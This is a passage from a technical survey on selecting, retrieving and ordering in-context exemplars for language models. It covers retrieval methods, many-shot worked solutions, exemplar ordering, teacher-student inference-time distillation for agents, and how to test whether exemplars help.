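Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on translating sentences such as "call Zoey's wife" into a formal notation. On MTOP, a set of such commands, a model with 2.7 billion parameters got 7.3% right with random exemplars, 48.7% with embedding similarity, 52.9% with BM25 and 64.2% with EPR. The small model could also score exemplars for a larger one. GPT-3 got 62.6% right with exemplars from this retriever and 52.5% with exemplars from BM25.

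These are large gains, but the task suits retrieval unusually well. In 84.5% of cases, the structure of the model's output matched an exemplar in the prompt, with only the names and other details changed. Changing the details of an exemplar rarely solves a reasoning problem. Later work refined the signal used to train the retriever. *Learning to Retrieve In-Context Examples for Large Language Models* (2023), for example, describes a separate reward model that learns from a language model's feedback and then trains the retriever.

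Another approach adds a second stage to ordinary retrieval. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, retrieved the 20 nearest exemplars and then used Jev models to estimate whether each one would be useful for the question. Jev models output probabilities for decisions instead of free text. Because 20 extra model runs per question are slow, they also trained a small network to imitate the estimates. With four exemplars, the small network raised average accuracy over plain similarity from 73.4% to 77.7% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 80.4% to 82.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 85.6% to 86.6% for Qwen3.8-Flash.

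All five of their datasets are classification tasks without reasoning traces, so the results are weak evidence about worked solutions. The results also show why a baseline without exemplars matters. Llama 3.2 1B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.7% accuracy when its prompt had no exemplars. Accuracy fell to 58.8% with four similar exemplars and to 57.9% when they were reranked.

### Similar wording and similar method

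*MathNet* (2026), a benchmark of competition problems, distinguishes three ways in which two maths problems can be similar: they can be the same problem in different notation or from a different viewpoint, be solvable with the same idea, or only belong to the same area. An exemplar is most likely to help if it shares at least the solution idea with the problem being solved. Embeddings capture this poorly because they also reflect topic and wording.

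*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) used that benchmark to separate similarity in wording from similarity in mathematics. Each of 500 problems had an equivalent in different words and near copies that kept the words but changed the mathematics, all within a collection of 117,088 problems. When the equivalent was heavily reworded, neither of two current embedding models ever ranked it first, though one placed it in the top ten in 55.4% of cases and the other in 21.0%. In one case, a near copy that differed from the original only in the direction of an inequality had a cosine similarity to it of 0.860, compared with 0.821 for the true equivalent.

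The near copies make retrieval harder in this test than it would be with an ordinary store of exemplars. When the right problem was in the top ten but not ranked first, a language model asked to pick the best of the ten chose it 5% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and the disguise. However, Rashid and Kellis found no benefit from putting the right problem and its solution in the prompt. On 210 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did about as well with an unrelated problem in similar words. It already got 97–100% of answers right when it finished within its token limit, so there was little left for an exemplar to improve.

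Instead of comparing texts, software can compare the steps. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SALA*, had a language model convert each question into a sequence of operations, such as defining an unknown, subtracting, multiplying and solving an equation. Their method then looks for stored questions with a similar sequence. Two solutions may split the same work into different numbers of steps, so it aligns the sequences by *dynamic time warping*, which lets one step match several. If $d(i, j)$ is the distance between the embedded descriptions of step $i$ in one sequence and step $j$ in the other, the cheapest alignment up to that point costs

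$$C(i, j) = d(i, j) + \min\{C(i-1, j),\; C(i, j-1),\; C(i-1, j-1)\}.$$

The average accuracy on two sets of maths word problems and two sets of commonsense questions, with a small number of exemplars per prompt, was:

| Exemplars chosen by | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 80.4% | 81.8% | 87.4% |
| EPR | 79.4% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Embedding similarity | 80.3% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
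| Sequence of operations | 82.8% | 85.2% | 91.4% |

Choosing exemplars with matching operations worked best for all three models. Choosing them by plain similarity made no difference to Llama 3 8B but added 2.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by far the strongest of the three, so similar questions can sometimes help with reasoning. EPR's large advantage on formal notation mostly disappeared.

### Many exemplars with worked solutions

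Chung and colleagues compared four ordinary models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters) with four reasoning models (Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1). The classification tasks included sorting bank customers' queries into 77 categories. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K, several subjects from MATH, and DetectiveQA, which asks about the plots of detective novels. Prompts for the reasoning tasks held up to 128 exemplars and used the datasets' own solutions.

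The ordinary models improved steadily on classification as the number of exemplars grew. Their accuracy on reasoning fluctuated and often ended lower, even for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the reasoning models generally gained from more exemplars on maths. Qwen3-14B solved 66.18% of the geometry problems with 16 exemplars and 73.07% with 128, and it wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens with 128.

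But Qwen3-14B's entire gain on geometry came with the last doubling, from 64 to 128 exemplars. It scored 65.76% with 32 exemplars and 65.14% with 64. On DetectiveQA, its accuracy fell from 75.97% with 16 exemplars to 72.73% with 128. OpenAI's gpt-5.2, a closed model that Chung and colleagues added for a later experiment, stayed at about 75–76% on geometry regardless of the number of exemplars. These figures also compare many exemplars with 16, rather than with none.

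Chung and colleagues then tested retrieval. They used embeddings to compare each question with those in the training set, then built one prompt from the most similar exemplars and another from the least similar. The most similar exemplars clearly worked best on the bank queries. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they did worse than both the least similar exemplars and an unselected set, on average over five models.

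One of their examples shows how this can happen. In the question, a perpendicular from the right angle of a triangle with short sides of 60 and 80 divides the long side in two, and the model has to find the length of one piece. The retrieved exemplar is about three adjoining right-angled triangles, each with a 60° angle, and is solved by halving 24 twice. The two problems have similar wording and diagrams, but the halving method doesn't help with the question. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that models often copy intermediate steps, and even conclusions, from an exemplar whose wording overlaps with the question.

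The least similar exemplars came from the same training set as the others, so a geometry question still got geometry solutions. The result therefore doesn't show that unrelated exemplars are best. Ji and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro also conflict with that idea, but they used far fewer exemplars, other tasks and a different embedding model, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

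### What the model takes from the traces

More exemplars could help simply by adding questions and answers or by making the prompt longer. To test this, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer in the geometry prompts but replaced every trace with a copy of the first one, so only the first exemplar had a trace that matched its question.

| Model | Traces | 16 exemplars | 128 exemplars |
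|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Matching | 57.62% | 67.01% |
| Qwen3-8B | One fixed trace | 57.62% | 65.76% |
| Qwen3-14B | Matching | 66.17% | 73.07% |
| Qwen3-14B | One fixed trace | 67.01% | 70.56% |

With 16 exemplars the swap made almost no difference. With 128 it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.5 for Qwen3-14B, or 6 and 12 of the 479 geometry questions. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models learn procedures from the traces. It is some evidence, but going from 16 to 128 exemplars still gave Qwen3-8B 8.1 of its 9.4 points, and Qwen3-14B about half of its gain, when nearly every trace was wrong for its question.

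They also switched off the Qwen3 models' own reasoning while leaving 128 exemplars in the prompt. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry fell from 73.07% to 65.76%. The drop fits their view that a model needs its own reasoning to use the exemplars, but a reasoning model would probably do worse on geometry without its reasoning whatever the prompt contained.

### Whose traces work best

Chung and colleagues next varied the source of the traces. They sampled ten solutions to each training question from several models and built prompts from correct solutions, wrong ones, or the first sample. A model generally did better with its own traces than with either the dataset's solutions or a stronger model's traces. This held even for some sets of its own traces in which every answer was wrong. Given 16 exemplars, Llama 3.1 8B solved 23.6% of the geometry problems with the dataset's solutions, 33.5% with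 a stronger model's traces and 35.6% with its own wrong traces.

Their explanation is that a model can follow reasoning more easily if it resembles what the model might have written. Wan and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from discarding wrong traces, but this is compatible with that explanation because they compared a model's correct traces with a mixture of its correct and wrong ones. A wrong trace in a familiar style can be worse than a correct one in the same style but better than a textbook solution that the model can't follow.

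The advantage over a stronger model depends on the number of exemplars. In a repeat of the experiment with five random orders, Qwen3-8B had these average scores on number theory:

| Traces from | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 83.5% | 85.2% | 88.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.3% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 83.6% | 87.4% | 91.1% | 88.5% |

The stronger model's traces worked better with up to 32 exemplars but were by far the worst with 128, which is hard to explain by style alone.

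Chung and colleagues also report that a model's own traces have less of an advantage over the dataset's as models improve, because stronger models can also learn from unfamiliar solutions. In their main experiment, Qwen3-14B gained less from its own traces than Qwen3-8B did. In the repeat, however, it gained more (3.0 to 4.5 points, compared with 0.2 to 3.0 for Qwen3-8B). The trend is plausible but not well established within this one family of models.

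### The order of the exemplars

Early studies found that reordering a few exemplars could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering exemplars with that of choosing different ones. They built ten sets of exemplars for each task, put each set in ten orders, and tested every combination on 500 questions. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as GSM8K, the choice of exemplars affected accuracy about 46% more than their order did.

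Some of this variation is probably noise. If a model got 80% of questions right on average and each new order randomly changed which ones, its accuracy on 500 questions would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points even if no order were better than another. But some orders really were better. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders on separate development questions, and the order that scored highest there also scored clearly above average on the test. About 250 development questions were enough to find such an order.

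The best exemplar order for GSM8K was no better than average on MATH. This is unsurprising, because each order was a fixed shuffle of an alphabetical list, such as putting the third exemplar first, and was unrelated to the exemplars' content.

In classification, order matters less as exemplars are added, but Chung and colleagues found that in reasoning, the differences between five random orders grew with the number of exemplars. When they repeated the experiment, the results only partly supported this. For Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 exemplars to 1.6 with 90, but for Qwen3-14B on number theory it showed no upward trend.

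They suspected that abrupt changes of subject were to blame. To measure these, they embedded each exemplar in full, with its trace and answer, and treated the ordered list as a path through the embedding space. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th exemplar, the path turns there by the angle

$$\theta_i = \arccos \frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1} \rVert \, \lVert e_{i+1} - e_i \rVert}.$$

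The sum of these angles is the path's total *curvature*. If three exemplars lie at A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (2, 1), the order A, B, C turns by 45° at B, whereas A, C, B turns by 162° at C because the path goes beyond B and then turns back.

Over random orders of 128 maths exemplars, curvature correlated with accuracy at −0.547, so smoother orders tended to do better. This correlation accounts for about 30% of the variation in accuracy, but it comes from only five orders per set of exemplars, and random orders differ little in curvature. For three exemplars $a$, $b$ and $c$ drawn at random from embeddings with variance $V$, the product $(b - a) \cdot (c - b)$ averages $-V$, and the squared length of each step averages $2V$. The typical cosine is therefore about $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, a turn of 120°, and the mean of the 126 angles in any random order will be close to that.

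A better test is to construct a smooth order on purpose. Checking all of them is impossible, since 128 exemplars have about $10^{215}$ orders. Chung and colleagues therefore treat the task as a travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS), gives each step from exemplar $i$ to exemplar $j$ a cost:

$$D(i, j) = \delta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij}$$

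The first term is the distance between the two embeddings, divided by the largest distance in the set. The second stands in for curvature, which the method can't compute for a single step. It takes the exemplar $k$ nearest to the midpoint between $i$ and $j$ and measures the angle between the step from $i$ to $j$ and a further step from $j$ to $k$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $k$ really lies between $i$ and $j$, going there afterwards means turning back, so the cost is high. The search then works like this:

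1. Start at one exemplar and always move to the cheapest one left.
2. Reverse stretches of the route wherever that makes it cheaper.
3. Cut the round trip at its longest step to get a list.
4. Repeat from up to ten starting points and keep the list with the smallest average turn.

All this takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the original order and then with CDS:

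| Task | Model | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | 76.0 → 81.2 | 74.7 → 78.1 | 75.4 → 80.8 | 75.8 → 76.0 |
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 → 65.6 | 65.8 → 68.3 | 65.1 → 68.9 | 73.1 → 73.9 |
| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | 89.6 → 89.3 | 91.1 → 92.6 | 88.6 → 92.0 | 91.5 → 91.9 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 → 85.6 | 88.0 → 87.9 | 86.3 → 87.8 | 90.9 → 90.7 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | 80.5 → 80.5 | 82.5 → 83.1 | 83.8 → 85.1 | 85.7 → 88.3 |
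| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 → 76.6 | 74.0 → 75.3 | 70.8 → 73.4 | 72.7 → 75.3 |

The largest gain is 5.4 points, for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 exemplars, and the average over the table is about 1.6. Qwen3-14B gained nothing overall on number theory, where Chung and colleagues point out that accuracy was already high. DetectiveQA scores move in steps of 0.65 points, which implies about 154 questions, so the largest gains there are four questions each. With a different embedding model, bge-m3, the 5.4-point gain shrank to 1.5.

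A smooth order also puts related exemplars next to each other, and that alone might help. As a control, Chung and colleagues built orders that kept the distance term but rewarded sharp turns:

$$D_{\text{high}}(i, j) = \delta_{ij} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{ij})$$

The smooth order beat this control in all 16 comparisons on geometry and number theory, by 0.2 to 7.7 points, which is good evidence that something beyond grouping matters. But the control is a deliberately bad order. On number theory with 16 exemplars, Qwen3-14B scored 79.3% with the control order, 85.4% with the smooth order and 86.7% with the order the exemplars happened to be in. Avoiding a bad order may matter more than finding an especially smooth one.

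### Choices in practice

Retrieving new exemplars for every question has a cost that accuracy scores leave out. Providers can reuse processed text, which is called caching, only when the prompt starts with the same exemplars each time. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, propose a compromise in which most exemplars are fixed and cached, and only the 20 most similar to the question change. Suppose that a prompt has 200 exemplars of 500 tokens each and a question of 100 tokens. By their formulas, attention then has to make roughly this many comparisons between tokens for each question:

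| Exemplars | Comparisons per question |
|---|---|
| All 200 retrieved | 10 billion |
| 180 cached, 20 retrieved | 1 billion |
| All 200 cached | 10 million |

In tests with two Gemini models, the mixed prompts matched or beat the best alternative. How the exemplars were chosen also mattered less as their number grew. On question classification, adding similar exemplars beyond 50 brought almost no gain, while adding random ones kept improving results up to 200.

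For classification or translation into a fixed format, there is a good case for retrieving similar exemplars, at least when there is room for only a few. For worked solutions, a fixed set is the safer starting point, because it needs no retrieval for each question and Chung and colleagues found similar questions harmful. Retrieval is worth adding there only if it improves results, and matching by operations looks more promising than matching by wording. Retrieval makes more sense for an agent, because its situation changes at every step, and the system in the next section retrieves exemplars at each step. With a fixed set, a developer has time to search for the best exemplars in advance, as BRIDGE does.

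The number of exemplars is worth testing for each model and task. With CDS, gpt-5.2 did better on geometry with 16 exemplars than with 128, at about an eighth of the prompt length, whereas Qwen3-14B needed all 128. Even one to three exemplars that are long traces can lower a reasoning model's accuracy. A test on 250 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 points at 80% accuracy, so a developer who sees a smaller difference can reasonably choose the shorter prompt.

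Traces the model generates itself cost little to produce and are probably the best choice for long prompts. With a few dozen exemplars or fewer, a stronger model's traces are also worth trying. The order should be chosen last, because any change to the set means ordering it again. CDS needs no labelled questions, while trying 30 orders on 250 development questions takes 7,500 model runs but measures accuracy directly. With either method, the developer orders the final set only once, and the resulting prompt can still be cached.

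## A complete system that replaces fine-tuning with retrieved traces

Someone with thousands of similar tasks can pay for a strong model on every task or fine-tune a cheaper model to imitate it. Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Distillation*, get an effect similar to fine-tuning without training. They have an expensive teacher model solve a few hundred tasks, store its reasoning, and show the most relevant pieces to a cheap, frozen student model on each later task. When the student seems unsure, the teacher takes over for one step.

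The teacher was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the main student was GPT-4.1-mini, both from 2025. At October 2025 prices, a million input tokens cost $3.00 with the teacher and $0.40 with the student.

They tested the system on two benchmarks for agents, which act in many steps and see the result of each action. ALFWorld simulates a household in text, where a task might be to find an object, heat it and put it somewhere. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, such as email and a music player, which the agent operates by writing code. The tests used 134 ALFWorld tasks and 168 AppWorld tasks.

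### One step of the algorithm

The teacher first worked through 500 other ALFWorld tasks and 147 other AppWorld tasks. For each task, the store holds the goal, the teacher's plan, and the observation, reasoning and action at every step. On a new task, the student sees the teacher's plans for similar goals and writes a plan of its own. Each step then goes like this:

1. Software compares the student's goal $g$, plan $p$ and reasoning $r$ with those at every stored step $i$, and averages the three similarities:

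$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[\cos(g, g_i) + \cos(p, p_i) + \cos(r, r_i)\bigr].$$

2. It puts the closest matches in the prompt, each with a few neighbouring steps. The default was six matches for ALFWorld and three for AppWorld.
3. The student writes three continuations, each with some reasoning and an action.
4. If the three actions are identical, the agent carries out that action. Otherwise the teacher chooses the action for this step.
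5. The environment returns a new observation, and the process repeats.

Suppose the student is holding a cold potato. If all three sampled actions are to open the microwave, the agent opens it. If two are to open the microwave and one is to go to the fridge, the teacher chooses the action, because all three must agree. On AppWorld, different code can do the same thing, so GPT-4.1-mini also judges whether the three actions are equivalent.

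Agreement is useful because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If the student picks the right action 80% of the time and one particular wrong action otherwise, three samples agree 52% of the time, and 98% of those agreements are correct. But if it picks the same wrong action 90% of the time, all three samples agree on that action in 73% of cases, and the system doesn't call the teacher.

### The effect of the exemplars and the effect of the fallback

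Sarukkai and colleagues tested exemplars and fallback both separately and together. Costs in this table are relative to the teacher's, which were $0.059 per episode (one attempt at a task) on ALFWorld and $0.589 on AppWorld.

| Setup | ALFWorld: success | ALFWorld: cost | AppWorld: success | AppWorld: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 89% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Student alone | 18% | 31% | 28% | 9% |
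| Student with exemplars | 87% | 43% | 55% | 15% |
| Student with fallback only | 63% | 42% | 41% | 30% |
| Student with both | 96% | 41% | 66% | 29% |

Exemplars account for most of the improvement on both benchmarks. Alone, they added 69 points on ALFWorld and 27 on AppWorld, and the fallback then added another 9 and 11. Without exemplars, the fallback would have added 45 and 13, so the two methods fix many of the same failures on ALFWorld, while their effects are nearly additive on AppWorld.

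The exemplars also shortened episodes from 27 steps to 12 on ALFWorld and from 19 to 12 on AppWorld. As a result, the student's cost on ALFWorld rose by less than half, even though each prompt more than tripled in length. In the full system, the teacher chose about 4% of the actions on ALFWorld and 22% on AppWorld.

It may seem odd that the full system beat its own teacher on ALFWorld. But the teacher had worked without exemplars, and when it received them too, it reached 94%. (One appendix also gives 94% for the full system, a difference of about three tasks.)

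Part of the jump on ALFWorld is probably due to format. A single exemplar per step was enough to reach 75%, perhaps because it shows which commands the simulated household accepts. Another student, Llama 3.3 70B, started at 50% and reached 87% with exemplars and 93% with both methods. On AppWorld, it started at 11% and reached 32% with exemplars and 44% with both methods.

Sarukkai and colleagues also tried calling the teacher at random steps to check whether disagreement picks the right ones. On ALFWorld, random calls on 20% of steps gave 64% success, about what the fallback achieved with calls on 10%. On AppWorld, random calls on 20% of steps gave 33% success, compared with 41% for the fallback at a similar rate. The student had no exemplars in these comparisons, so they don't show how much the fallback improves on random calls in the full system.

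### The number of exemplars and the size of the store

Success on ALFWorld rose from 75% with one exemplar per step to 81% with two and 86% with four. Six to ten exemplars gave 86–88%, while the cost rose from 43% to 61% of the teacher's. On AppWorld, success was 49% with one exemplar and peaked at 57% with five. With three to seven exemplars, it varied between 52% and 57%, which could easily be chance, since the standard error on 168 tasks is almost 4 points.

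On ALFWorld, the student needed only a fairly small store, solving 83.6% of tasks with 100 demonstrations and 87% with 500. On AppWorld, even five demonstrations clearly improved on the student alone, but success was still only 55% with all 147. Larger stores also made the student cheaper to run, because better matches led to shorter episodes. On ALFWorld, its cost fell from 58% of the teacher's with 20 demonstrations to 43% with 500.

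Retrieving new exemplars at every step saved money but barely changed accuracy. When Sarukkai and colleagues instead retrieved whole episodes once, at the start, and left them in the prompt, the success rate stayed at 87% on ALFWorld and went from 55% to 54% on AppWorld. Costs rose from 43% to 54% of the teacher's on ALFWorld and from 15% to 24% on AppWorld. A whole episode often has 10 to 20 steps, most of them irrelevant to the current decision.

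### Coverage gaps and hard tasks

On 53 AppWorld tasks, the student with exemplars failed where the teacher had succeeded. Sarukkai and colleagues used a Gemini model to identify the decisive difference between the two attempts and judge whether the exemplars could explain it. The model linked 48 of the failures to the exemplars. Of these, 33 were *coverage gaps*, in which no retrieved exemplar showed the behaviour the student needed.

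In one case, the task was to remove certain songs from a Spotify queue. The teacher deleted them from back to front so that the positions of the remaining songs didn't shift. One of the student's three exemplars showed how to fetch the queue, but none showed how to delete songs from it, and the student failed.

Coverage gaps are a plausible explanation, but the evidence for them is weaker than the count suggests. The Gemini model was asked what the exemplars had failed to teach, which invites this kind of answer. Gaps also weren't counted in the tasks that the student solved, and if they were equally common there, they would explain little. And the analysis doesn't distinguish behaviour missing from the store, which more varied demonstrations would fix, from behaviour that was stored but not retrieved, which calls for better retrieval.

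The full system also fell further behind the teacher as tasks got harder. AppWorld's developers sorted the tasks into three levels by hand:

| Level | Tasks | Student alone | Full system | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 51% | 91% | 96% |
| 2 | 48 | 29% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 63 | 6% | 43% | 71% |

Sending every level 3 task straight to the teacher would raise overall success from 66% to 78%, but it would raise the cost from 29% to 71% of the teacher's. Someone would also have to label the tasks by difficulty in advance.

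### Limits of agreement as a signal

There is some independent support for using agreement. In *Don't Overthink It* (2026), steps where sampled actions mostly agreed belonged more often to tasks that ended in success. But an unsure student doesn't always need the teacher. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, proved that with a limited budget for calls, the best rule is to call the strong model where it improves the odds most:

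$$\Delta = P(\text{teacher is right}) - P(\text{student is right}).$$

If the student has a 40% chance of being right and the teacher 45%, calling the teacher raises the chance of a correct answer by 5 points. If the chances are 70% and 95%, it raises it by 25 points. A rule based only on the student's uncertainty would favor calling the teacher in the first case.

Noorani and colleagues therefore trained a small predictor to estimate how often the teacher would disagree with the student's answer, minus how often it would disagree with itself. Training the predictor requires only samples from both models, not correct answers. It worked better than measuring agreement among the student's samples, particularly for code and database queries, where equivalent answers can look very different. But it brings back a training step, which Sarukkai and colleagues wanted to avoid.

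Querying a small model many times can also cost more than calling the large one directly, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out. Here the added cost is modest because the three samples share one prompt. Only the output triples, and most of the cost in these tasks comes from the input.

### When the demonstrations pay for themselves

The teacher's demonstrations cost money before the student has solved anything. If $C_{\text{demo}}$ is their total cost, and $C_{\text{teacher}}$ and $C_{\text{system}}$ are the costs per episode of the teacher alone and of the full system, the system breaks even after

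$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{demo}}}{C_{\text{teacher}} - C_{\text{system}}}$$

episodes. On ALFWorld, 500 demonstrations at $0.059 cost $29.50. The system costs $0.024 per episode and saves $0.035, so it breaks even after $29.50 / $0.035 ≈ 843 episodes. On AppWorld, $86.73 of demonstrations and a saving of $0.42 per episode give 207.

If the demonstration tasks are part of the work, this estimate is cautious, because the teacher would have had to solve them anyway and the savings start with the student's first episode.

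The result for ALFWorld depends on prices and on the size of the store:

| Change | Saving per episode | Episodes to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.035 | 843 |
| All prices halve before the demonstrations | $0.018 | 843 |
| Only the teacher's price halves, after the demonstrations | about $0.007 | about 4,500 |
| 100 demonstrations, with the system at 58% of the teacher's cost | $0.025 | about 240 |

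If the teacher's price alone fell by a little over 60%, the system would save nothing. The figure in the last row is probably too high, because it uses the student's cost with a store of 20 for a store of 100. A small store is also safer when the task keeps changing, because a new version of the task may need new demonstrations.

Sarukkai and colleagues left caching out of their calculation, and including it could change the result for AppWorld. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found that caching cut the cost of a web research agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 78%. A teacher working alone can reuse its cached history from step to step, but the student's exemplars come before its history and change at every step, so nothing after them can come from the cache. If the teacher read 90% of its AppWorld input tokens from the cache at $0.30 per million and wrote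 the rest to the cache at $3.75 per million, an episode would cost about $0.15, less than the system's $0.17. Moving the exemplars to the end of the prompt would let the student use caching too. Retrieving exemplars once per episode might also become cheaper than retrieving them at every step, because unchanged exemplars could be cached.

The calculation also excludes the cost of failed tasks. On AppWorld, the system saves $0.42 per episode but succeeds 17 percentage points less often. If a failure costs more than about $2.50, for instance because someone has to repair the damage, the teacher alone is the better choice.

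Newer models also change the comparison. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.1 solved 86.5% of the same AppWorld tasks without exemplars, more than the teacher did here. A better cheap model would leave less room for exemplars to help.

### Agents that store their own successes

An agent can also generate its own demonstrations instead of taking them from a stronger model. In an earlier paper, *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) had GPT-4o-mini build its own store. The agent starts with 4 to 18 episodes supplied by people and attempts a series of training tasks. Only successful attempts go into the store, because it is hard to tell which steps of a failed attempt were good. The stored attempts can then serve as exemplars for later tasks.

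They tested this on ALFWorld, on InterCode-SQL, where the agent explores a database to answer a question, and on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements to make new ones:

| Agent | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-provided exemplars only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus its own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Plus selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |
| Fine-tuned on the selected episodes | 96% | 79% | 74% |

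Most of the gain came early, with the agent reaching 84% on ALFWorld after 100 training tasks and 89% after 3,500. Runs with the same setup could produce stores of traces of quite different quality, because an early success influences how the agent solves later tasks.

The selection in the third row makes use of these differences. Five agents build separate stores, and each time the stores double in size, a copy of the best one replaces the worst. At the end, software keeps one success per training task, the one with the highest score

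$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the agent retrieved episode $\tau$ during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the agent solved that task and 0 otherwise. An episode retrieved eight times in a solved task and twice in a failed one scores 0.8. The score measures association rather than cause, so an episode retrieved mostly in easy tasks can score well without helping. Comparing only episodes that solve the same training task reduces this problem.

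*From Deferral to Learning* (2025) describes a system that adds the strong model's help on hard questions to the weak model's later prompts. This made the weak model more accurate and reduced calls to the strong one. The store in *Inference-Time Distillation*, by contrast, stays fixed after the teacher provides its demonstrations.

### How good the comparison with fine-tuning is

The last row of the table above shows GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the same episodes that the prompted agent could retrieve. Fine-tuning did better on two of the three benchmarks and worse on the other. The later study had a similar result on ALFWorld, where a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini reached 94% and the full system 96%, a difference of about three tasks.

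Fine-tuning could still be cheaper to run. GPT-4.1-mini without exemplars used about 1,500 input tokens per step on ALFWorld. If a fine-tuned version also finished in 12 steps, an episode would cost roughly $0.008 at the ordinary price, a third of the system's $0.024. Providers may charge more for fine-tuned models, which would narrow the gap.

The attempt to fine-tune on AppWorld failed. The commercial training services returned errors, and Llama 3.3 70B went from solving 11% of the tasks before training to 0% after, although its training loss had settled, so something was probably wrong with the setup. Sarukkai and colleagues reasonably take the failure as evidence that fine-tuning agents is difficult, but it is weak evidence of how well a fine-tuned agent can perform.

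How training data is prepared can greatly affect an agent's performance. In *Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026), one version of a small agent trained on 404 teacher demonstrations solved only 5.0% of its test tasks and often produced output that software couldn't parse. Another version trained on the same number of demonstrations solved 72.4%.

Others have since trained much smaller models for AppWorld. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a teacher's episodes in simulated apps, none of them from AppWorld, and raised its success on the same test set from 25.2% to 74.5%. Pu, Li and colleagues (*Explore More, Drift Less*, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning on 90 AppWorld tasks and reached 86.9%. Both results are well above the prompted system's 66%, and neither agent calls a teacher while it works.

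The fine-tuned systems also took far more effort. Lee and colleagues generated 13,506 teacher episodes, and Pu and colleagues ran about 259,000 attempts during training. Exemplars almost doubled GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on AppWorld with 147 demonstrations and no training.

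## Testing whether the exemplars help, and why they sometimes hurt

Exemplars helped on AppWorld, but on competition maths, showing reasoning models correct solutions to similar problems has made them clearly worse. Nobody can yet predict reliably whether exemplars will help or hurt with a given model and task, so developers have to test them. The test is easy to get wrong, and some apparent gains from exemplars turned out to come from the way software scored the answers.

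### A fair comparison

A good test runs one model on the same new questions with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| No exemplars | What the model can already do |
| Random exemplars | Whether exemplars help at all |
| Retrieved exemplars | Whether choosing them for each question adds anything |
| Corrupted exemplars, with scrambled or swapped traces | Whether the content of the traces matters |

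All four prompts should contain the same instructions, including one to reason step by step if the model doesn't do so anyway. The same software should extract the answers, and the model should have the same token limit for its own reasoning with each prompt. Repeating the test with several random sets also makes sense, because one set can do well by chance.

Suppose a model scores 70% without exemplars, 78% with random ones, 78% with retrieved ones and 77% with scrambled traces. The exemplars help, but retrieving them works no better than choosing them at random, and the model probably takes little more than the layout from them. If scrambling the traces brought the score back down to 70%, the gain would come from the traces themselves.

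Using the same questions throughout also makes the comparison more precise. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the model solves only with exemplars, $c$ the number that it solves only without them, and $n$ the number of all questions. Questions with the same result both times cancel out, so the difference in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}.$$

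Cheng and colleagues report how many of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions Llama 3.1 8B failed with and without eight exemplars. It failed 91 questions in both conditions, another 92 only without the exemplars, and another 91 only with them. The exemplars therefore improved the score by one question, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is $\sqrt{183}/1319$, or about 1 percentage point. A gain of less than two points would be hard to distinguish from chance, even on this fairly large test.

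Small tests give much noisier results. On an AIME benchmark with 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If adding exemplars corrects four wrong answers but makes one right answer wrong, accuracy rises by 10 points, with a standard error of 7.5 points.

### Gains that come from the scoring

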